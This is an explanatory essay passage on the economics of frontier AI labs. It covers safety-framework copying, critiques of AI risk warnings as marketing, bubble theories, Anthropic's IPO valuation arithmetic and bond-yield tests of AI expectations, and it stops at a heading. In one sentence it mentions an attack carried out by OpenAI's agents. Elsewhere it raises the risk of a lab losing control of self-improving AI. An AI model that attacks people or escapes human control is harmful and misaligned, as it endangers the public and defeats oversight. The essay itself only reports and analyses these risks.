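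Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this has worked. Recruits can also favor a company only for the safety practices they can see. A reputation for safety also attracts people who make models more capable. The State of AI, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Coxon, the pretraining researcher who resigned in September 2026, had joined Anthropic earlier that year for its safety reputation.

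Publishing safety methods requires less of rivals, who can save money by copying a good technique whatever they think of its purpose. In 2023 Anthropic said that it generally kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up the field, while it released a steady stream of safety research. Safety and capabilities research are not always easy to separate. People in AI safety have long argued about whether human feedback training, which helped make chatbots worth selling, was "really" safety research, as Anthropic says it was.

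Law deals with externalities most directly, because it imposes on every lab a burden that none would accept alone. Amodei writes that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version. According to Lansing, the company tells investors that its advocacy could slow its growth relative to competitors, and that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less open rivals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also warns of investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in visa decisions. If regulators do treat open companies more harshly, other labs will learn to disclose less.

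A successful lab can also use its influence to weaken rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than no bill. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

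### What rivals copied

The best-documented case of copying is the safety framework, a published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group outside the company, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require them. Anthropic also says that some companies have copied its classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to get help with biological weapons.

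Rivals have been slower to copy a more intrusive practice, giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's work. Anthropic promised to do this in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example may not be the only cause, since OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

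The difference between the pledge and the actual arrangement matters because a weak arrangement can earn a lab much of the same credit with recruits and customers as a strong one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions.

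The potentially most costly commitment did not last even at Anthropic. Earlier versions of its scaling policy committed it to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, but version 3 dropped that unilateral commitment. A personal post by someone involved in the change, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That condition was honest, but it made the promise least reliable under strong competition. GovAI thinks it better to admit such limits than to keep promises that a company won't follow, but worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is harsher, saying in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in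 sector* that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

Labs have therefore copied documents and filters more readily than measures that would let outsiders inspect them closely or force them to wait. A few cases can't establish a rule, but the economics would also lead us to expect this pattern.

### Leading speeds up the field

Amodei accepts the main objection to his strategy. He says a race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals respond to a better model with more spending and earlier releases, and investors who see one lab succeed will fund others.

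In the previous section's worked example, each month of delay made the winner's model 2 percentage points more likely to be safe. If a careful lab brings the whole field forward by three months, and every lab loses that time for safety work, its influence has to raise the chance of a safe model by 6 points in some other way to offset the loss. Nobody has measured either effect for real labs.

One reply is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have careful companies at the frontier. This is more convincing for a single lab than for labs as a group, since every lab can make the same argument while adding to the competition. Amodei's version relies less on the assumption that powerful AI is inevitable. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a lab can improve how its rivals build it.

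A lead can also give a lab time for safety work. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when all teams know each other's strength, the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead without falling behind. On this view, commercial success gives a lab time that it can use for safety later, provided that the lead is long enough to be useful and the lab does eventually use it for safety.

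People disagree about whether Anthropic gives up enough of its commercial success for safety. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed signs that the company is accelerating, including compute deals worth $500 billion and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, including the biological safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He called the compute and research spending ordinary business. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

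The two lists can't settle the argument, because the strategy would produce both. A lab that is trying to lead for the sake of safety will buy as much compute as one that only wants to win. The two would act differently only when safety required giving up the lead. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", which would justify never giving up first place. Amodei has since written that a race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic can fall behind for a while without the strategy failing. Its decision in November to delay its next frontier training run is an early test of whether it will accept falling behind.

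## Two views of the boom: a sales story heading for a bust, or speculation that builds useful things

Some observers see the AI boom as a financial event and consider the danger of AI secondary or doubt that it exists. Both those who call the boom a sales story and those who defend bubbles as useful expect investors to lose money, but they disagree about whether anything worthwhile will remain.

### Warnings as advertising

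Self-improvement that makes a lab hard to catch might also make its models hard to control. Critics say this danger helps to sell the technology's promise. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could wipe out humanity. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, since a sincere warning can also work as an advertisement.

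In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls such warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and his former colleagues believe what they say, but he objects that their fear also serves as a request for money, because it implies that conscientious people have to build this technology before reckless people can. He also argues, less convincingly, that language models could not plot against anyone because they have no goals of their own. A system can do harm whether or not "goal" is the right word for what drives it, as the attack by OpenAI's agents showed.

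The critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms. Marcus (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026) believes that constant focus on the end of the world has made those harms worse. Marx (*Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, 2026) calls environmental damage the greater threat and says that disaster stories impress investors. Ball (*We’re all going to die, but not from AI*) also blames journalists for assuming that the people who build AI know best what to fear from it.

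Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several analysts in the week of Coxon's resignation whether the warnings impress investors. Naveen Sarma of S&P said that the end of civilization doesn't come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger slightly helped the companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He also thought the attention was welcome just before a share sale. These are only a few people's impressions, but they suggest that the warnings don't scare investors away. If investors never ask about extinction, fear of it probably doesn't explain much of a trillion-dollar valuation.

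### What the warnings cost

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to accusations that the labs use fear to hype their products, to distract people from present harms, or to win regulations that shut out smaller competitors. He calls all three clearly false.

Alexander points out that experts with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Alexander also shows that Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI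 or Anthropic existed.

This is good evidence that the labs did not invent their fears to sell shares. It doesn't weaken Serazio's or Seymour's argument, because both already accept that the fears are sincere. Their argument doesn't require a deliberate scheme. If investors favour founders who expect AI to transform the world, they will end up funding sincere believers, and people who expect AI to be that powerful often fear it too.

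A better test is whether a warning costs the company anything. Some do:

- Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some investors expect talk of doom to backfire, by prompting the White House to take a share of the company and dilute everyone else's.
- The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning that followed Coxon's resignation, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Anthropic had already lost federal business over the limits it put on military use.
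- Anthropic's prospectus warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. After an accident, a court could read years of executives predicting one.

Other warnings require little sacrifice. In June 2026, with its share sale approaching, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* described as an odd paper for such a company to publish. The paper reported that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, which would please shareholders. It also said that more time would probably be a good thing, but Anthropic gives up nothing until rivals accept its conditional offer to slow down. Anthropic also delayed a training run on its own in November, which is harder to explain as publicity.

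The marketing critique can also become an excuse for not looking at what AI can do, even though a sales pitch can be accurate. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, complains that many on the left have treated AI as something to hate, mock and ignore all at once.

### How a story spreads

The economist Robert Shiller, in *Narrative Economics* (2019), argued that popular stories help to cause booms and slumps, and that they spread like diseases. He borrowed a standard model from epidemiology. Let S be the share of people who haven't yet caught the story, I the share who are telling it, and R the share who have lost interest. Then

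dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

where c measures how catching the story is and r how fast people tire of it. The number of tellers grows as long as cS is greater than r, and shrinks once too few new listeners are left.

Suppose the story spreads at a rate c of 0.4 a month and people drop it at a rate r of 0.2. At the peak, about 15% of people are telling the story, and about 80% eventually pick it up. If c rises to 0.6, the peak doubles to 30%. The equations have no term for truth, so whether a story is true matters only if it makes people readier to repeat the story or slower to drop it. The story fades even if nobody refutes it, and if the people telling it are the ones buying the shares, demand for the shares fades too.

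Coxon's resignation fits this account fairly well. Ball observes that Coxon's claims weren't new (the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject in 2014), yet they drew much more attention. A young insider who gives up his job makes an old argument easier to repeat. Rising share prices can do the same for the promise of self-improving AI, because people like to talk about investments that have made someone rich.

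But nobody can measure c and r in advance, so the model can describe almost any boom after the fact. AI investors also get new evidence every quarter. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose almost fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and a story that keeps getting such support need not die out the way an influenza epidemic does.

### A powerful technology and slow institutions

People can doubt the investment story without doubting the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organizations will adapt more slowly, and that this will set the pace of change.

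Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. People who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles tend to ignore the trials, while those who want to protect existing institutions usually point them out and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe. They place many AI chief executives among the believers in superintelligence, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who agree that capabilities decide everything and therefore want to slow them down.

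They take recursive self-improvement seriously too, but want to measure it on open-ended research. Most existing tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Kapoor and colleagues' view implies that a lab could be right about what its models will be able to do and still go bust because customers took too long to use them. To an investor who wants a 12% annual return, income that arrives three years late is worth 29% less, and the rent on the data centres is still due in the meantime.

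### Why prices might rise and fall without a mania

A boom followed by a crash looks like proof that investors lost their heads. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer an explanation in which everyone is rational. It builds on their earlier work, which starts from a textbook formula for the price of a share:

price = D / (k − g)

D is next year's dividend, k is the return that investors require, and g is the rate at which the dividend will grow. If k is 10% and everyone is certain that g is 5%, the share is worth 20 times its dividend. If g is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, average growth is unchanged, but the share is worth 12.5 times its dividend in one case and 50 times in the other, an average of about 31. The uncertainty raises the price by more than half because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away.

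By the same arithmetic, the self-improvement story can raise the price that even doubtful investors will pay. An investor who is certain of 5% growth pays 20 times the dividend. One who sees a 95% chance of 5% growth and a 5% chance that self-improving AI raises it to 9% pays 24 times the dividend, or 20% more. The formula assumes that growth lasts forever, so it exaggerates the effect of very high rates. Testing whether AI shares actually contain such a premium requires market data.

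Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this work to AI. As AI's economic importance becomes clearer, share prices should fall relative to earnings. The models don't predict when the boom will end, or whether it will end badly.

The 2009 paper adds a second mechanism, which concerns the kind of risk that investors face:

1. A new technology starts on a small scale. If it fails, only its owners lose, and investors can protect themselves by holding many other shares. They accept a fairly low return.
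2. Good news about the technology raises expected profits, and the price goes up.
3. The good news also makes it likelier that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everyone's wealth then depends on how well it works, and holding other shares offers less protection.
4. Investors therefore demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay. Near the point of adoption, this effect can outweigh the good news.

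A company that investors expect to pay out $100 in ten years is worth $61 today if they require a return of 5% a year. If good news lifts the expected payout to $130 and the required return to 6%, the price rises to $73. If more good news lifts the expected payout to $140, but adoption now looks certain and investors require 10%, the price drops to $54.

Investors in this model never expect the fall in prices. It looks inevitable in hindsight because historians study the technologies that succeeded, and for those technologies the required return rose.

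Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found a serious weakness in the second mechanism. They reran Pástor and Veronesi's code and got a crash in share prices only in the simple version of the model, in which the economy decides once, on a fixed date, whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from "never" to "now", which makes the required return jump. If firms can adopt whenever they like, the required return rises gradually, and good news raises prices by more than the higher return lowers them. In the example above, a rise in the required return from 6% to 6.5% would have left the price at about $75, slightly higher than before.

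Market history doesn't fit the mechanism well either. The mechanism predicts that prices fall while profits are still improving, but when dotcom shares collapsed, profitability was falling too. From October 2022 to December 2025, the profitability and share prices of AI companies rose together. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble does burst, fear of economy-wide adoption is unlikely to be the reason. The remaining explanations are disappointing profits, investors losing faith in the story, or the first mechanism. Under the first mechanism, prices can crash because investors learn how fast AI companies will grow, so a crash alone would not show that investors had been foolish.

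### What a bubble can build

Carlota Perez, a historian of technology, argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that bubbles are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. In her account, investors rush in and build far more infrastructure than anyone can use profitably, and a crash follows. Governments then rewrite the rules, the cheap infrastructure remains, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy over the following decades.

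William Janeway, an economist and venture investor, argues that the waste may be unavoidable. Nobody can calculate the return on a network whose uses don't exist yet, so investors who insist on a calculation won't fund it. He also separates useful bubbles from harmful ones. A bubble in shares can ruin its shareholders but leave the assets behind, while one funded by bank credit can also make banks fail. This distinction matters for AI because much of the money for data centres is borrowed.

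Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber emphasize coordination in *Boom* (2024). Suppose a chip maker, a power company, a data-centre builder and a lab each have to invest $10 billion, and each gets $15 billion back only if all four invest. If each thinks each of the others is 80% likely to invest, the chance that all three will is 51%. The expected return is then $7.7 billion, less than the $10 billion investment, so everyone stays out. At 95%, the chance is 86% and the expected return is $12.9 billion, so everyone invests, and the plan works because they all believed it would. A shared, slightly exaggerated story about the future can raise their confidence enough to make them invest.

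Two objections apply to AI in particular. First, buildings and power lines last for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a long slump would waste more of this investment than of an investment in track or cable. Second, the coordination argument applies equally to things that nobody should build, because it explains only how a boom gets a project done.

### Start-ups funded in hot markets

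There is some hard evidence that abundant money changes what investors are willing to try. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) studied 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and followed them to the end of 2010. It measured how hot the market was by counting how many other start-ups got their first funding in the same quarter.

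The raw averages show the pattern. The last three rows cover only companies that went public.

| | Funded in active quarters | Funded in quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed within three years of first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

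Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf then controlled for factors such as industry, period, location and the year a company went public. Moving from a quarter at the 25th percentile of activity to one at the 75th raised a company's chance of failure from 20% to 35%, but added $54 million to its value if it went public. If investors had merely funded worse companies, the successes should have been smaller too. Bigger successes alongside more failures suggest that investors took larger risks.

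Exciting new technologies are risky and also attract investors, so those risks might have come from the ideas rather than the money. To separate the two, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with how risky the next start-ups are. But pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, so start-up funding tends to rise when buyout funding does. When they used only the part of start-up funding that buyout fundraising predicted, both effects got larger. The method fails if something else, such as general optimism, drives buyout fundraising and also changes investors' appetite for risk two years later.

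Individual investors behaved differently in hot markets than at other times, so the effect did not come only from newcomers. But the bigger successes went mainly to experienced investors, those with at least five investments in the previous two years. Inexperienced investors had the extra failures without clearly bigger successes.

The study is weaker support for the idea that bubbles are useful than it first appears. Leaving out start-ups funded in 1998–2000 cuts the effect on failure by more than half, though the effect on value remains. The study also doesn't show that start-ups funded in hot markets are worth more on average. Of those funded in quieter quarters, 13% went public at an average value of $200 million, or $26 million per start-up funded. If a hot market adds $54 million to that average value but lowers the share going public to 10%, the figure per start-up funded is $25 million.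 By this rough calculation, hot markets widen the range of outcomes but barely change the average.

In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain why very novel technologies may need a hot market. Investors prefer to fund experiments in stages so that they can stop if one fails. Suppose two start-ups each need $5 million for a test and another $20 million if they pass. The novel one has a 10% chance of passing and would then be worth $100 million. The safe one has a 90% chance and would then be worth $29 million. If the second payment is sure to be available later, each project is worth about $3 million on average after costs. If investors fear that it won't be, they can provide all $25 million at the start, but then they pay for the second stage even if the test fails. The safe project would still make about $1 million on average, but the novel one would lose $15 million,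 so investors would not fund it.

Frontier labs were once in a similar position to the novel start-ups in the 2013 study. Anthropic, for example, sought billions in 2023 for models that did not yet exist. The labs are now far larger than any company in that study. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, draws on the wider research to conclude that booms affect which companies get funded, regardless of the opportunities available, and so help steer innovation. If investors in a boom reward companies for promising self-improving AI, more money will go toward automating AI research, where more cautious investors might have chosen something else.

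### What this means for safety

If the critics who see the boom as a sales story are right, during the boom labs will favour safety work that makes their models look powerful, such as tests for frightening future abilities, and neglect less dramatic harms. When the story stops attracting money, safety teams will shrink along with everything else that investors' money paid for. A lab short of money also can't afford to build its next, more dangerous model, which reduces one risk, but its existing models will still be in use and will still need monitoring.

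Kapoor and colleagues would worry less about the labs' budgets, because they expect much of the protection to come from outside the labs. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes fields partly because of safety concerns, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks is itself a safeguard. A boom does little to pay for this kind of safety, since investors earn no return on a public health agency or a better-prepared court.

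Perez is more hopeful about the long run. She allows for neglect during the boom but expects laws, standards and professional bodies to follow the crash, once investors have lost their influence and everyone can see what the technology does. AI has already departed from that order, because the first laws requiring safety frameworks came during the boom. But those laws are new, and a struggling industry might persuade governments to relax them.

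The hopeful view also assumes that society can learn from the boom's accidents and repair the damage. That assumption is reasonable for bankruptcies, fraud and most software failures, but much less so if, before the crash, a lab builds AI that can improve itself without human help and loses control of it. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, the losses from failed experiments fell mostly on investors who had chosen the risk and could lose only what they had put in. A failed experiment at a frontier lab may also harm many people who never invested in it.

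## What investors are paying for: self-improvement or present sales

The prospect of self-improving AI can influence labs through money only if investors pay for it. Some clearly do, since they have put billions of dollars into start-ups with little else to offer. It is harder to tell what Anthropic's investors are paying for, because the company offers that prospect but also had revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter.

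### "Closing the loop" in Anthropic's prospectus

Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, anyone who buys the shares is betting on recursive self-improvement, knowingly or not.

Anthropic has warned investors that its own models write more and more of its code and "increasingly perform our research", according to Nolan. A week later, it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Crossing that threshold would trigger extra safety rules.

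Both passages are risk warnings, and Anthropic has legal reasons to include them. Shareholders can sue if a prospectus hides a known danger or exaggerates a benefit, so the warnings are probably sincere. But they aren't a plan for making money. They also don't imply a closed loop, because progress can speed up dramatically while people still choose which problems to work on.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic acknowledges its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. A lab that failed to automate its research while its rivals did would probably fall behind, but that is true of any powerful tool, so the claim about losing to rivals is less striking than it sounds. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, which would be an odd way to sell shares if the main attraction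 were AI that builds its own successors. "Core business plan" may well describe what Anthropic intends to do, but it is less convincing as a description of what Anthropic asks investors to pay for.

Anthropic's leaders have made bolder forecasts outside the filing. In May 2026, co-founder Jack Clark said there was an over 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

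### Start-ups with little else to sell

Two researchers who left Anthropic in December 2025 founded Mirendil, which announced in June 2026 that it had raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation. It had no product, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). Mirendil wants to build AI that designs experiments, evaluates models and runs the next round of training, and to sell it to organizations without a machine-learning team, such as a university biology lab.

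This pitch is hard to reconcile with the labs' pitch that the first to have self-improving research will stay ahead. If Mirendil can sell such research to anyone, other labs will soon catch up. Nvidia has invested in both Mirendil and Anthropic, so it doesn't have to choose between the two pitches.

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. By December it had raised $1.2 billion for a team of 43, or about $28 million per person. In *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), he reports that the company has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He also claims that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere. Dean doesn't say which metrics the tenfold figure is based on, and the number of loops doesn't show how much they improved the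 models or infrastructure. The company has begun to share early results, but only with a small group of other companies. Its investors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

Press reports from the spring of 2026 describe two more such companies, neither of which had a product on sale. Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder David Silver led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, raised about $1.1 billion to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, raised at least $500 million to automate AI research itself.

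Sales can't explain these prices. The investors were paying for the idea and the people, since a larger company might buy a team of famous researchers even if the idea failed. But the four start-ups together raised only about $3 billion, roughly 2.5% of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale.

### What a price of $1.75 trillion requires

After Anthropic's first day of trading, the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion. Forecasting the profits behind such a figure is close to guesswork. As Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, argues, the inputs to these calculations usually matter far more than the mathematics. It is easier to work backwards, from the price to the sales that would justify it:

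sales needed = V × (1 + r)^T / (M × m)

V is today's price, r is the yearly return investors want, T is the number of years they wait, M is a mature company's price as a multiple of its yearly profit, and m is the share of sales it keeps as profit.

If investors did not have to wait for profits to grow, a company worth $1.75 trillion at 25 times earnings would need a yearly profit of $70 billion. If it kept 25 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, it would need yearly sales of $280 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that pace, so it would have to sell about four times as much.

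But Anthropic does not have those sales yet, and investors want a return for waiting. If they wait five years and want 10% a year, the company must be worth 1.1⁵ times today's price by then, or $2.82 trillion. To be worth that much, it would need a profit of $113 billion and sales of $451 billion, nearly seven times the present level. Sales would have to grow by 46% a year.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last row uses a price of $2.2 trillion, because Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above the offer price by December 4.

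| Assumption changed | Yearly sales needed after five years | Multiple of present sales | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $451 billion | 6.6 | 46% |
| Profit is 35% of sales | $322 billion | 4.7 | 37% |
| Profit is 15% of sales | $752 billion | 11.1 | 62% |
| Price is 20 times profit | $564 billion | 8.3 | 53% |
| Price today is $2.2 trillion | $567 billion | 8.4 | 53% |

The calculation leaves out Anthropic's cash, which makes the price easier to justify, and any new shares it issues to staff, which make it harder. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports an estimate by Theory Ventures, an investment firm, that a $2 trillion valuation would require 50% growth, the same rate the formula gives.

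Few companies of Anthropic's size have grown 46% a year for five years, but Anthropic grew 47% in the third quarter alone, and its revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. Half of the Fortune 500 pay it at least $100,000 a year, Fried reports, and those customers spend less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it, so it has room to grow. But an analyst in the same article estimates that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software, and revenue of $451 billion would be 30% of that. To earn that much, Anthropic would probably need some of the money that companies now spend on wages.

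Anthropic's sales are also less secure than their growth suggests. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and many customers pay by usage without a multiyear commitment. Between 5% and 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules. Some outside experts think many of them were querying Claude to train rival models.

Growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates the annual return for someone who buys at $2 trillion and holds for ten years. In the bad case, the slowdown continues and sales level off at around $21 billion a quarter, or about $82 billion next year. In the good case, next year's revenue is $193 billion. In both cases, revenue then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. The buyer earns 11.4%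 to 13.9% a year in the good case. In the bad case, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5%, which is less than the roughly 5% on a US Treasury bond. Buying at $1.75 trillion would add about 1.4 percentage points to each figure, so the bad case would roughly match the Treasury bond.

Profit margins would have to improve as well. Anthropic's operating margin was 8% in the second quarter, but it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo attributes most of the change to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. The longer trend is better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

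Sales growth alone can therefore justify $1.75 trillion, without a closed loop, if it continues at about 46% a year for five years and Anthropic becomes much more profitable. An investor who expected sales to quadruple in five years (32% a year) would pay about $1.05 trillion on the same assumptions. To pay $1.75 trillion, they would also have to believe there was something like a 10% chance that Anthropic gets so far ahead that it is worth $8 trillion in today's money.

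### What moved the price

In the weeks before the share sale, Anthropic's price seemed to follow its sales more than the prospect of self-improving AI. In October, *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* (Wilkins, 2026) described once-faithful backers who doubted the $2 trillion target after a presentation of the company's results. Parekh reports that some investors began to discuss $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead. On November 2, Anthropic added its warning that AI might imminently make its progress much faster. Eight days later, according to Phalippou, Anthropic filed for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. The target might have risen instead if investors had been waiting for news of faster progress.

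This is only suggestive, because banks often price new shares low so that they sell easily, and investors may have missed a sentence among more than 90 pages of risk factors. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of listing and were about 45% above it by December 4, a swing too large and fast to be explained by changes in Anthropic's sales or in the prospects for self-improving AI.

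Damodaran (2026) writes in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* that he had expected investors to "price" Anthropic using popular measures such as annualized revenue, rather than value it from its expected cash flows. If investors did price it this way, the calculations above show what has to happen for buyers to do well, but not what those buyers believe.

Present sales are also hard to separate from self-improvement. Customers pay Anthropic's high prices because its models are among the best, and keeping them that good may require AI that speeds up research. An investor who has never heard of recursive self-improvement may still be relying on AI to automate a good part of that research.

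### Interest rates as a test

A share price reflects investors' hopes for both the technology and the company, which makes the two hard to separate. Interest rates avoid this problem because explosive growth or human extinction would affect all savers, whichever lab was responsible.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and a later paper. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have less reason still. In both cases borrowers must offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. In a standard model, the rate is roughly

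real rate = ρ + θg + h

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If growth jumps to 10%, it is 11%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, it is 8%.

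Chow and his co-authors found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Because long-term real rates were low when they first wrote, they concluded that markets did not expect AI to cause either extreme soon.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell for ordinary Treasury bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds, and they stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if each release had made explosive growth or disaster seem more likely. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the fall means that investors lowered their growth forecasts, thought extreme outcomes less likely, or both. Investors may have expected even better models. But the period had few major releases, and other news also moves bond yields.

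The bigger limitation is that bond yields barely respond to beliefs that fall well short of certainty. Take a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years. Growth will be 2% for the first ten years, after which it may jump to 10%. With the values of ρ and θ above and no risk of extinction, the real yield depends on how likely investors think the jump is:

| Chance of the jump | Real yield on the bond |
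|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 10% chance of an explosion adds only 0.3 percentage points to real rates. A bond's payment is worth much more to people if they haven't become rich, so the scenario without an explosion largely determines its price. But a small chance of an enormous payoff can add a lot to the price of a leading lab's shares. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that most investors do not confidently expect an explosion, but poor evidence about whether a 10% chance of one is raising Anthropic's share price.

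Interest rates were higher by the autumn of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors put the Treasury yield at about 5% in October, and Damodaran writes of "rising rates". The rise is consistent with the theory, but these yields also reflect expected inflation and government borrowing. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres will also push up rates, even if no lender believes in recursive self-improvement. Repeating Andrews and Farboodi's method with inflation-protected bonds and the model releases of 2026 would be a better test.

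### Is AI speeding up AI research?

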